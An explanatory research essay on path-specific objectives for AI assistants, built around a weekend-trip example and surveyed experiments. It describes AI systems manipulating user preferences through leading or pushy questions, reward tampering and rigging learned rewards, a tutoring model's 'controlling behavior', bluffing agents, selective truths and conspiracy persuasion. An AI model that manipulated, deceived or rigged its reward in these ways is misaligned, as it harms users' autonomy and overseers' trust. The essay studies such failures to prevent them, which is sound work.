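The second experiment is closer to a conversation because the delicate state is what users like. It uses a simulation that Krueger and colleagues built, in which neural networks recommend articles to simulated users. A user who gets a good recommendation becomes more loyal and returns more often. Users also become more interested in the kinds of articles they see.

Each network adjusts its predictions to the clicks it observes, and at intervals the best performers replace the worst. Fitting predictions to the latest clicks doesn't reward a network for having made its users more predictable, but this selection over several steps favours networks whose users have become easy to predict. Krueger and colleagues found that selection made a large difference, with accuracy rising faster and users' interests moving further. The extra movement appeared only among networks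 with accuracy above 60 percent, so it seems a network has to be fairly good at the task before selection has this effect.

Farquhar and colleagues ran the simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, for 2,000 steps, with selection every ten steps. They treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, on the view that it is fine to win people's loyalty by serving them well. They left the networks' ordinary learning alone and changed only the score used for selection, so that it rated each network against the preferences users would have had by default. They tried three ways of estimating those preferences:

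- The *fixed state* uses the preferences that users had at the start.
- The *policy baseline* simulates how preferences would have developed if a system had recommended articles at random.
- The *state baseline* uses a rule for how preferences tend to move by themselves. Here, the rule was that each user's favourite kind of article becomes slightly more of a favourite at each step.

Over 100 random seeds, all three reduced how far preferences drifted by the end of training, compared with ordinary selection. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy was about the same as before, and loyalty changed as much as it did under ordinary selection, as intended. The extra computation added less than 15 percent to training time.

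Krueger and colleagues had instead tried rotating the networks between groups of users, so that no network would benefit from having changed its own group. In Farquhar and colleagues' runs, the rotation seemed to work at first because it slowed learning. Later it improved accuracy, and preferences ended up drifting more.

Preferences still drifted under all three versions of the path-specific objective, and even random recommendations moved them somewhat, because the simulated users come to like what they are shown. The objective removes the reward for drift but doesn't prevent drift that happens without a reward.

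Both experiments support the claim that an agent with a path-specific objective won't use the delicate state as a tool, at least in simulations whose designers know exactly how that state responds. They provide no evidence on whether the agent will still look for information, because the barging agent can see where the person is and the recommender receives feedback after each recommendation without asking for it. An assistant planning somebody's weekend would have to ask what that person wants.

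### The weekend plan under a full cut

A developer who worries about manipulation might apply the method to the whole user, treating both the current preference and the reply as delicate. The case for this *full cut* is that an assistant can influence what people say as well as what they want, and that Williams and colleagues' models learned to manipulate because users' reactions determined the reward. Ignoring everything that passes through the user also spares the developer from deciding which influences are acceptable.

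If the default action is to send a city plan at once, 60 percent of users want a city trip, 40 percent want a hike, and the assistant can't learn from a reply which trip a user wants. Its fixed policy for the second message is to deliver a city plan when it has no other information. The objective now uses these default values to evaluate every possible first message, so the plan is always a city plan and suits 60 percent of users.

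| First message | Ordinary score | Score under the full cut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| City plan at once | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Neutral question | 0.75 | 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 |
| Leading question | 0.95 | 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 |

Cutting every path through the user removes the leading question's advantage, as the developer intended, but also the neutral question's. All three paths from the first message to the score run through the user, so the only effect of asking that still counts is the 0.05 penalty. The assistant therefore sends the city plan without asking.

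On average, this leaves users 0.15 worse off than the neutral question does. Those who wanted a city trip gain 0.05 because they don't spend time on a question, but those who wanted a hike go from 0.45 to 0.

Raising the stakes doesn't help. Suppose a plan of the wrong kind ruins the weekend and scores −10 instead of 0. Acting at once would then score 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4, while asking neutrally would actually still score 0.75, since the assistant would never send the wrong kind of plan. But under the full cut the neutral question scores −3.45, so the assistant still won't ask. If asking carried no penalty, the two options would tie, and training still wouldn't favor the question.

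The assistant would still not ask if the developer made the neutral question the default action. The reply would then take the value it would have had after a neutral question, whatever the assistant actually sent. Sending a city plan at once would score 0.80 under the objective, while asking would score 0.75. The assistant would get credit for acting on an answer it never received, though its plans would still score 0.60 in reality.

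### Reacting without seeking

The assistant can still respond to its user under the full cut. Suppose the app asks every user the neutral question before the assistant gets involved, or a developer scripts the assistant's first message. By the time the assistant writes the second message, the reply and the preference are already fixed. The second message has no arrow to either of them, so there is nothing to cut, and the path-specific objective is the same as the ordinary one. The reply's value of information is still 0.20, and every optimal policy still sends a hiking plan to a user who asks for one.

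Under a full cut, the first message no longer gives rise to an instrumental control incentive on the reply. The objective sets the reply to its default value, so swapping in the reply to a different first message doesn't change the objective's value. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that intention requires the same kind of path as this incentive, so the assistant can't intend to change a preference, and it can't intend to get an informative reply either.

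An assistant can therefore be "responsive" in two senses. It *reacts* if it changes what it does because of information it would have received anyway, and it *seeks* if it acts in order to get information. Cutting every path through the user removes the incentive to seek but keeps the incentive to react.

The difference shows up when some users volunteer what they want. If a quarter of them do, the default reply is informative a quarter of the time. Under the full cut, acting at once then scores 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.65, because the assistant uses what those users say, and either question scores 0.60. More generally, if a fraction v of users volunteer their preference, acting at once really scores 0.60 + 0.20v, so a neutral question is worth asking whenever v is below 0.75. An assistant under the full cut won't ask at any value of v, so it will serve the users who speak up and guess what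 the others want.

The same split appears in work on agents whose users can correct their goals. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, describes a grid world where an agent is initially rewarded for gathering rocks. The user wants diamonds instead, and will update the reward if the agent visits them. One design plans each step as if its current reward function will stay in place, and switches to the new one if an update arrives. It neither avoids the user nor seeks them out. Another design's score depends on what the user truly wants, which it treats as unknown. If it trusts the user, it visits them as soon as possible.

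Everitt, Hutter and colleagues warn that an agent with an incentive to learn more about a user's preferences might forcefully interrogate the user. Cutting every path through the user rules this out too, so a developer who mostly feared an assistant that pesters people might accept the drawbacks.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) discusses a parallel case in which the human's message is an instruction to shut down. One design it considers, based on Taylor's proposal, evaluates the agent's actions with the instruction held at a value the agent can't influence. Such an agent prepares for whatever instruction it may get and has no incentive to influence which one it gets. But like the assistant that won't ask, it gains nothing from a better-informed message, so it also has no incentive to make sure that the person is properly informed before giving the instruction.

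Even the incentive to react depends on how the objective fills in the default values. In another example from the comments on Taylor's post, an agent sees a coin land and makes either a paperclip or a staple, and then a button is pressed if the coin came up heads. Paperclips are worth something only if the button is pressed, and staples only if it isn't, so the sensible policy is to make a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails. But Taylor's rule, when set to ignore effects through the button, samples the button press independently of the coin. If paperclips are worth more, the agent always makes paperclips. One commenter thought this was right, since the coin matters only through the button. Another replied that an agent should be able to react to evidence about a channel without trying to influence the channel.

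Farquhar and colleagues' definition avoids this problem because it computes the default values from the same chance terms as the actual situation. Suppose that before the assistant writes anything, a user mentions that their new hiking boots have arrived, and only people who want a hike say this. If the objective drew a default preference at random from all users, the user would still have a 60 percent chance of wanting a city trip, and the assistant would send a city plan. With the same chance terms, this user's default preference is a hike, so the assistant sends a hiking plan worth 0.5.

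## Which paths can be cut while questions keep their value?

The full cut removes the reason to ask because it ignores a message's effect on what the user says as well as on what the user wants. Asking a question has to affect what the user says, but an assistant can plan a weekend without affecting what the user wants. The *partial cut* ignores a message's effect on the user's preferences but still counts its effect on what the reply reveals. Farquhar and colleagues' objective allows this because they define it for any set of arrows that the designers choose to keep. In their terms, the current preference stays in the delicate state and the reply moves to the robust state.

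### Removing one arrow

In the weekend diagram, the partial cut deletes the arrow from the first message to the current preference and keeps the other five. Two of the three paths from the first message to the score begin with that arrow, so both disappear. The remaining path is first message → reply → second message → score.

(In a longer conversation, the arrows from replies to later preferences would have to go as well. Someone who writes out their reasons for wanting a city trip may come to want it more, so an assistant could change a preference by getting the user to write.)

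The objective then rates each message by the user's *baseline preference*, meaning what the user would want if the assistant had taken the default action instead. If the default is to send a city plan at once, the baseline preference is simply the user's original leaning. The score of a first message a is

$$S(a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[u\big(P_{\bar a},\ \pi_2(R(a, P_{\bar a}))\big)\Big] - c(a)$$

where P_ā is the baseline preference, R(a, P_ā) is the reply that a user with that preference would give to message a, π₂ is the rule for choosing the second message, u is what the plan is worth, and c is the cost of asking. The message a can change the reply but not the preference. Under the full cut, the default message ā would take its place in the reply as well.

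After a neutral question, all users name their baseline preference and get the right kind of plan, so the score is 0.75. Acting at once still scores 0.60. Asking therefore raises the score by 0.15, the same gain as under the ordinary objective, so the assistant again has a reason to ask.

The assistant's choice again depends on the stakes and on how many users say what they want without being asked, so it asks whenever the benefit of asking outweighs the drawbacks.

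### Leading questions and pushy questions

A loaded question can change what hikers want or only what they say. The leading question in the weekend example changes what they want. Under the partial cut, the objective uses the answer that a user who still wanted a hike would give. If that answer is honest, the assistant sends a hiking plan, and the leading question scores 0.75.

The leading question now ties with the neutral one, because it has lost only the 0.20 it used to gain from converting hikers. An assistant could therefore ask it without penalty, and real hikers would still end up wanting a city trip. Which question an assistant asks in practice depends on factors outside this calculation, such as how the wording affects people's honesty.

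A pushy question that makes every hiker say "city", regardless of what they want, still gains nothing and scores 0.55 after the penalty for asking. If it distorts the answers of only a fraction p of the hikers, it scores 0.75 − 0.20p. The developer therefore doesn't have to add a rule against pushy questions.

| First message | Ordinary score | Full cut | Partial cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City plan at once | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
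| Neutral question | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Leading question (changes what hikers want) | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Pushy question (changes only what hikers say) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Despite the penalty for distortion, the assistant will ask a somewhat pushy question if it is the only one available and p is below 0.75, because some honest answers are better than none.

### Scoring the real conversation

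The partial cut depends on how a hiker would have answered a question if that question had not converted them, and nobody ever observes that answer. A developer might prefer to let the conversation run normally and then compare the delivered plan with the hiker's baseline preference.

This is close to a design that *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* calls a counterfactual reward function. The agent optimises the reward function it would have ended up with if a fixed, safe policy had been acting in its place. In the grid world with rocks and diamonds, the safe policy walks to the user and stays there. An agent that has learned how the user changes the reward can predict that the user would have chosen diamonds, so it collects diamonds. But the agent may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy.

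In the weekend example, this change breaks the tie. A converted hiker says "city" and gets a city plan, but the plan is worth 0 because the baseline preference was a hike. The leading question's value falls to 0.55, and the neutral question's value stays at 0.75.

However, the tie breaks only because a path has reopened from the first message to the score, through the current preference, the reply and the second message. The assistant therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the preference, though it now gains by keeping the preference a good guide to the baseline. It could do that and still change the preference. A message that turned every hiker into a city lover and every city lover into a hiker would leave the replies just as informative, provided the assistant knew to interpret them in reverse. The assistant would also have a reason to withhold an explanation that might change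 the user's mind before they answer.

Cutting the arrow leaves the assistant indifferent to the user's current preference, while scoring the real conversation gives it a stake in that preference until the reply arrives.

### Why the stated request is the wrong target

Both versions need the baseline preference, which isn't written down. Scoring the assistant on whether it delivered what the user asked for would be easier, because the request is in the transcript.

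Suppose the developer keeps the partial cut but makes this one change. The user's reply now affects the score directly, so the assistant has a direct incentive to influence the reply. The pushy question gets every user to request a city plan, the assistant delivers it, and the score is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. The neutral question scores 0.75. The objective counts every delivered plan as a success, including those for the 40% of users who never wanted a city plan.

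Cutting the arrow to the preference doesn't help here, because the pushy question never touched the preference.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws a similar contrast between two ways of learning from people. In reward modelling, a model learns to predict reward from people's feedback, and the agent maximises the model's output. The person's preferences affect the reward only through the feedback, which also depends on what the agent has done, so the agent can aim to get particular replies. In the diagram for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an arrow runs directly from the person's preferences to the reward, and what the person does, including any reply, serves only as evidence about those preferences.

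### Learning without steering the lesson

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while already acting on it. Such an agent may be able to get more reward by steering what it learns towards a reward function that is easy to satisfy, much as the assistant gains by turning hikers into city lovers.

They call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that learning it means finding out which environment the agent is in:

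$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

The agent's actions can affect what evidence appears in h, the full history of what it did and saw, but they can't affect which reward function R goes with which possible environment μ. Learning a reward function is therefore Bayesian updating, in which evidence shifts the agent's beliefs about a fact that is already settled.

A weaker condition is that the process be *unriggable*, meaning the agent's policy can't change the reward function it should expect to learn on average. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because a Bayesian who understands where the evidence comes from can't expect it to move their estimate in a chosen direction. In the weekend example, the assistant starts with a 0.6 probability of "city". After the neutral question, it is certain of "city" for 60 percent of users and certain of "hike" for the rest,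 so its average estimate is still 0.6. If it learns current preferences after the leading question, the average rises to 1, so the ordinary objective is riggable. Scoring by the original leaning is uninfluenceable, since that leaning was settled before the assistant wrote anything.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer. Being a banker is worth 10 and being a doctor 1. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses the career by choosing which parent to ask. The child would ask the mother even if doing so took 1 off the value of either career, because being a banker would still be worth 9, compared with 1 for asking the father and becoming a doctor.

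In a less obvious case between these, each parent's answer is an independent coin flip. The choice of parent doesn't change the odds, so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the "right" career depends on which parent the child asked.

Unriggability alone can still allow a lot of manipulation. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white and is rewarded if white wins, or plays as black and is rewarded if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards without swapping sides. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, but the agent is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

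They also describe how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by using the reward function that the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy. For example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope an hour from now can write its own and put it in. If the agent is told to maximise the reward function the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, it can still put in its own, but it gains nothing by doing so. The baseline preference works in the same way.

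To test whether an agent of this kind still asks questions, Armstrong and colleagues used a small grid world based on the career example. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1, and the father stands closer than the mother. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct and compared an ordinary agent with a counterfactual agent, which optimises for what the mother would say.

| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent | Counterfactual agent |
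| --- | --- | --- |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother although it knows her answer; earns 9.5 | Goes straight for the money; earns 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoids asking and goes for the money; earns −0.1 | Goes straight for the stethoscope; earns 0.9 |
| Independent coin flips | Asks the father because he is closer; earns 2.45 | Asks the mother; earns 5.0 |

The counterfactual agent asks unless it already knows the answer. Asking is worth little in the last row, since taking the money without asking would earn it 4.9. The ordinary agent doesn't ask in the middle row because, without an answer, it treats both careers as equally likely to be right. It therefore expects 4.9 from taking the money, and asking could only lower that.

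Asking questions is still useful here because the answer is a fact that the agent can discover but not create. This requires someone to specify the fact in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, and a conversation in which users work out what they want is similar to such a process.

### A preference model trained beforehand

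The redesigned recommendation feed from Everitt and colleagues follows the same approach. It is scored by the clicks that a model of the user's original opinions predicts. Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a path-specific objective that holds preferences fixed at their starting values. The system still has an incentive to influence the predicted clicks, and it does this by picking posts that the user would have liked with their original opinions.

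This depends on the model's training data. If the data come from people who had already scrolled through a feed of provocative posts, the model will predict the clicks of provoked users, and the system will get credit for provoking them. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it by itself.

Whether such a model leaves the assistant a reason to ask questions depends on how much information the model contains and who can see it. Suppose every user fills in a questionnaire before the conversation, and the developer uses the answers to score the assistant but doesn't show them to it. The assistant then scores 0.75 for asking a neutral question and 0.60 for acting at once, as it should. If the assistant can read the answers, it scores 0.80 without asking, and a question would only waste the user's time.

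A preference model based only on the average user causes a different problem. It would score any city plan at 0.6 and any hiking plan at 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, whoever receives it. An assistant that asked and then sent hikers a hiking plan would lose points. After asking, it could score at most 0.55, by ignoring the reply, so it wouldn't ask. A preference model needs more information about the individual user than the assistant has, or questions lose their value as they did under the full cut.

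### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and an assistant share one reward function that only the person knows. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), the game draws the reward parameters from a fixed distribution at the start, and the assistant's policy can't depend on them directly because the assistant never sees them. The paper's environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, too many for the assistant to try one by one.

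Nothing that happens later changes the parameters, so the diagram never contained the arrow that the partial cut deletes, and the assistant can learn what the person wants but not change it. The person also has a reason to help it learn. In an example from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an expert who simply goes for the highest reward shows a robot where that reward is and little else, while an instructive demonstration shows it both places where rewards are high. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found that in larger games the person teaches in this way, and the robot achieves more by interpreting the person's actions as teaching.

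*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. Its system, REVOIR, keeps a short, weighted list of guesses about what the user intends. For each question it might ask, it picks an intention according to the weights, has a language model play a user with that intention, updates the guesses on the simulated answer, and estimates how good its next action would be. It asks the question only if this estimate, minus a penalty for the messages, exceeds the value of acting now.

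REVOIR was tested on simulated household cooking tasks in which the user has hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences, about 6 points more than an assistant that always asked. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

REVOIR also accounts for users correcting mistakes unprompted. In the weekend example, suppose a hiker who receives a city plan can write back to get a hiking plan, which lowers that hiker's score by c. Acting at once would then score 0.6 + 0.4 × (0.5 − c) = 0.80 − 0.4c, so the neutral question is better only if c is above 0.125. In a question-answering test with a small model, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer clarifications in total (questions plus corrections) once users could correct it.

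*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* gives conditions under which an agent that learns preferences in this way can have only one motive for influencing what the user tells it, which is to make it more informative. For the weekend assistant, they amount to these:

- The reply doesn't affect anything except through the assistant. If typing "city" automatically booked a hotel, the assistant might want the user to type it for that reason.
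- The reply is informative only about the user's preferences, and not about how the rest of the world works.
- The score doesn't depend on the reply. Scoring by the stated request breaks this condition.

Even then, the assistant has to interpret replies correctly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what the assistant can infer from an action depends on the user's whole policy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else. The designer has to supply a model of that policy, because the assistant never observes the user's true preference and so can't use it to check its interpretation.

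The incentive to distort can return if the assistant misjudges what a reply reveals. Suppose it has learned that everyone answers "city" to the pushy question, but it still interprets "city" as sincere. It will expect the question to make it certain that the user wants a city trip and to earn it 0.95, though the real score is 0.55. Its average estimate will rise from 0.6 to 1 even though the user's preference hasn't changed, so its learning is riggable in Armstrong and colleagues' terms. To avoid this, the assistant must use the same model to predict replies and to interpret them.

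REVOIR doesn't guarantee such a match. It simulates answers by having a language model play the user, but it updates its guesses by having a language model rate how well each one fits the conversation. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that it still works reasonably well when its model of the user is inaccurate, but they haven't yet evaluated it with real people.

An assistance game keeps questions valuable and steering worthless by assuming that preferences don't change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) rejects this assumption and models a person's preferences as reward functions that the AI system can alter. In that setting, common practices for training recommenders and reward models most closely resemble objectives that reward the system for changing preferences. If a developer designs a system as an assistance game but takes the reward from users'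 ratings at the end of a conversation, the score reflects the user's preference at that point, and the leading question earns 0.95 again.

### Rewarding the assistant for information

A developer worried that an assistant won't ask questions could also reward it directly for learning about the user. The usual measure is *information gain*, the amount by which an answer reduces uncertainty. In the weekend example, the assistant starts with about 0.97 bits of uncertainty (an even split would be 1 bit), and the neutral question removes all of it.

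This measure doesn't depend on what the information is for. The neutral question would still gain 0.97 bits even if hiking plans were worthless and the answer couldn't improve the plan. Asking which of eight colours the user likes best could gain 3 bits without improving the weekend plan. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a version of REVOIR that maximised information gain. It answered ambiguous questions about as accurately as the original when the conversation ended with the assistant's answer, but with one of their models it asked noticeably more questions.

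A more serious problem is that an assistant can reduce its uncertainty by making the user more predictable. After the leading question, every user wants a city trip, so the assistant is certain of the current preference before anyone replies. Both questions gain 0.97 bits and so earn the same bonus. However large that bonus is, the leading question stays ahead by its 0.20 lead on the ordinary score.

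In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) saw something like this when they trained a language model to teach simulated students who preferred either stories or hands-on activities. After each turn, a second model estimated the student's preference, and the teacher received a bonus based on that estimate. Some versions of the bonus rewarded confidence in the estimate, whether or not it was correct, and others rewarded a higher probability on the correct preference.

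The teacher rewarded for confidence pushed everyone towards hands-on learning. In one conversation, a student says they love stories and games, and the teacher replies, "I actually prefer hands-on learning too" and starts a series of experiments. The student soon agrees that they learn best by doing. A judge model compared this teacher with one trained without the bonus, and rated the confidence-rewarded teacher better in 96 percent of conversations with hands-on students, but in only 0.5 percent of those with students who liked stories. Wan and colleagues call this pushing "controlling behavior" and attribute it mainly to the rest of the reward, which didn't depend on what kind of student the teacher had.

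A teacher rewarded for increases in accuracy did better than the one without a bonus for both groups, winning 56.5 percent of comparisons for hands-on students and 94 percent for the others. (Paying for accuracy itself at every turn, instead of for increases, made conversations drag on, since each extra turn earned another payment.)

The weekend example shows why accuracy helps. Before any message, the assistant assigns the user's original leaning an average probability of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The neutral question raises this to 1, a gain of 0.48. After the leading question, an observer who takes replies at face value is certain that every user wants a city trip. That matches the original leaning of only 60 percent of users, so the gain is 0.08. If the bonus has weight λ, the neutral question scores 0.75 + 0.48λ and the leading question scores 0.95 + 0.08λ, so the neutral question scores higher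 when λ is above 0.5.

The correct answer in Wan and colleagues' experiment came from the instructions they gave each simulated student at the start. It stayed the same even when the student came to prefer the teacher's way of learning, so it served as a baseline preference. Real users have no such label, and if a developer asks for their preference only at the end of the conversation, the bonus will reward the teacher for changing their minds.

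## Can the assistant still correct a user's mistaken beliefs?

Suppose a user asks for a hike only because they mistakenly think the museum is closed this weekend. If they knew it was open, they would ask for a city trip. A helpful assistant would tell them it's open, but the correction works by changing what they want, and the assistant gets no credit for that under the partial cut.

### Goals and beliefs

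The weekend diagram has one node for the user's current preference. To represent a mistake, the diagram needs to make that preference depend on two more nodes, the user's *goal* (such as seeing the museum if possible and otherwise getting some fresh air) and the user's *belief* about the facts. The arrow from the first message to the current preference then becomes two arrows, one to the goal and one to the belief, and a developer can cut either without cutting the other.

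The cautious choice is to remove the assistant's incentives to influence both the user's preferences and the user's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues list beliefs, along with preferences and political views, among the things that it may be unethical for a system to influence systematically. But Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, point out that an agent with no reason to influence a person also has no reason to teach them.

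Three users show what is at stake:

- The *mistaken hiker* asks for a hike only because they think the museum is closed.
- The *mistaken city-goer* asks for a city trip only because they think the trail is closed.
- The *informed hiker* wants a hike and has the facts right.

As before, a city plan is worth 1 to someone who wants a city trip, a hiking plan is worth 0.5 to someone who wants a hike, and an extra message lowers the score by 0.05. Each number below is the score for sending the message minus the best score without it.

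| Objective | Tell the mistaken hiker that the museum is open | Tell the mistaken city-goer that the trail is open | Tell the informed hiker, falsely, that the trail is closed | What the designer needs to know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold beliefs fixed and serve the request | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | What the user would have requested by default |
| Hold beliefs fixed and serve the goal | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | The user's goal and the facts |
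| Leave beliefs open | +0.45 | −0.55 | +0.45 | Which changes in preference come from beliefs |
| Leave beliefs open to accurate, relevant statements only | +0.45 | −0.55 | −0.05 | The same, and which statements are accurate and relevant |

Suppose a user asks for a hiking plan because they mistakenly think the museum is closed. If the objective holds the user's beliefs fixed and serves the request, the assistant scores 0.5 for sending the plan. Explaining that the museum is open would score only 0.45, because the objective evaluates the conversation as if the user still thought it was closed. The assistant therefore sends the plan, and the user spends the weekend hiking when they would rather have gone to the museum.

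If the objective serves the goal instead, the assistant sends the mistaken hiker a museum plan without explaining why, and this scores 1. This overrides the user, and if the assistant has misjudged the goal, the user gets neither what they asked for nor what they wanted. It is also unclear how broadly to define the goal. Someone may want to see the museum only to have an interesting weekend, and an assistant that serves a goal that broad can justify ignoring almost any request. If the plan counts only when the user follows it, the method also fails to serve the goal, because someone who thinks the museum is closed won't go, and under this objective no explanation can change that.

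If the assistant can still gain reward by changing the user's beliefs, it has an incentive to correct the mistaken hiker, but it would get exactly as much reward for lying to the informed hiker. It also gains by not correcting the mistaken city-goer, who is already easy to please. The assistant therefore corrects mistakes only when doing so increases its reward.

### Would the truth win anyway?

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that people were not consistently harder to convince of false things than of true ones, which makes rewarding useful falsehoods a more serious problem. Participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. In an experiment with 1,092 people and a model without its usual safeguards,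 arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. People also found the model more collaborative when it argued for the theory, and rated its arguments as stronger. An assistant trained on users' ratings could therefore receive more reward for misleading them.

When the researchers told an ordinary model to use only accurate arguments, the share of clearly false claims it made in favour of the theories fell from 22.8 to 5.9 percent, and the amount it raised belief in them fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Arguing against the theories still lowered belief by about 11 points. This supports opening the belief path only to accurate statements, but accuracy isn't enough, because the model still moved people towards theories that are mostly false.

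The designer needs a standard of relevance as well as fact-checking, partly because true statements can mislead. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that a game character built to deceive relied on misdirection, such as true statements and strategic framing, 95.8 percent of the time instead of making things up. An assistant could tell the informed hiker that the trail is muddy and that the museum has a new exhibition but leave out that the wildflowers are at their best, and fact-checking wouldn't catch the omission.

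The accuracy rule also doesn't help the mistaken city-goer, because it filters what the assistant says, and here the assistant says nothing. A possible fix is to score the plan by the user's goal and the real facts, but require the assistant to deliver whatever the user ends up asking for. Correcting the mistaken hiker then raises the score from 0 to 0.95, and correcting the mistaken city-goer raises it from 0 to 0.45. Lying to the informed hiker lowers it from 0.5 to −0.05. This gives the assistant a reason to influence beliefs deliberately, but mostly towards the truth.

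("Mostly" because a lie can still lead to the right plan. If the mistaken hiker won't believe that the museum is open but will believe that the trail has flooded, the lie scores 0.95. The accuracy rule is still needed to remove that reward.)

### Defining deception

A false statement can also be an honest mistake, so a rule against deception needs more than a fact-checker. Ward, Toni and colleagues give a formal definition in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). As Starace and colleagues restate it, a speaker S deceives a listener T about a claim φ if three conditions hold:

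1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S doesn't believe φ.

Under the definition, both belief and intention are inferred from behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true and would act differently if it had observed that φ is false. Intention has much the same meaning as in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition.

The lie to the informed hiker meets all three conditions. The assistant intends the hiker to switch to a city trip, because it wouldn't need the lie if the hiker were going to switch anyway. The hiker acts as though the trail is closed, but the assistant doesn't, since it would still send someone else along it. An assistant can also count as deceptive without lying, if it keeps quiet to protect a mistake that benefits it. But the leading question from the weekend example doesn't have to create a false belief.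 If it only makes hiking seem unappealing, it steers the user without deceiving them, so a ban on deception wouldn't cover it.

The third condition requires someone to know what the assistant believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes the pragmatic view that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict what the system does, but describes problems in applying this to language models. *AI Deception* (2025) avoids the question by defining deception as signals from a system that induce false beliefs and lead to actions that benefit the system. This is easier to check, but it also counts honest errors that happen to benefit the system.

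### Cutting the path or checking the message

Ward and colleagues experimented with reinforcement-learning agents and with language models whose goal was to be evaluated as truthful. Because an agent can't intend an outcome it can't influence, cutting the path from the speaker's message to the listener's decision removes deception as they define it. Sahbane and colleagues, including Ward, tried this in two small games.

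In the first example, a signaller is strong 90 percent of the time and weak otherwise. It chooses to defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees only this choice decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for the action that suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). A weak signaller gets 2 points if it pretends to be strong but is attacked and gets only 1 if it retreats, so ordinary training teaches it to bluff. With a path-specific objective that ignores the effect on the opponent, the signaller does what suits its type and so signals honestly.

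In the second game, the signaller sees a number and the listener has to bet on it. The signaller usually scores only when the listener bets correctly, but one time in ten it would score more from a particular wrong bet. The path-specific agent learned nothing because it could score only by influencing the listener. With that path cut, every message was equally good. The same problem arises with the mistaken hiker.

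Sahbane and colleagues' alternative, *shielding*, leaves the path open but checks each candidate policy for deception in every possible situation, and training accepts a better policy only if it passes. The shielded agent learned to report the true number every time, which is the best honest policy. But the method requires a safe starting policy and a known listener, and checking every situation would soon become impractical outside a toy game.

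In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measure how much further a listener's beliefs are from the truth at the end of a conversation than at the start, and train a model to reduce that gap. In one task, a language model playing a seller describes a house to another playing a buyer. Reinforcement learning reduced the gap to 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned model. The average task reward was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53, though both varied a lot between conversations.

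The measure improves when the listener moves closer to the truth, so it can reward an explanation. The researchers also considered measuring the total amount of belief change, but that would penalise correcting someone as much as misleading them. Measuring distance from the truth, however, requires a list of the true facts, which they had because they had written the house's features themselves.

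### Reading intent from behaviour

Early tests on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, show how hard it can be to judge a model's reasons. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, a user who thinks they are having a heart attack asks GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 tells them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the researchers add that an ambulance is already on its way, it tells the user to chew an aspirin unless they are allergic. By the behavioural test, GPT-4 intended to get an ambulance called. So a model can hold back useful information for the user's own good.

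In the same test, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. It more likely refused because the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous. A naive reading of the test would instead imply that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make explosives.

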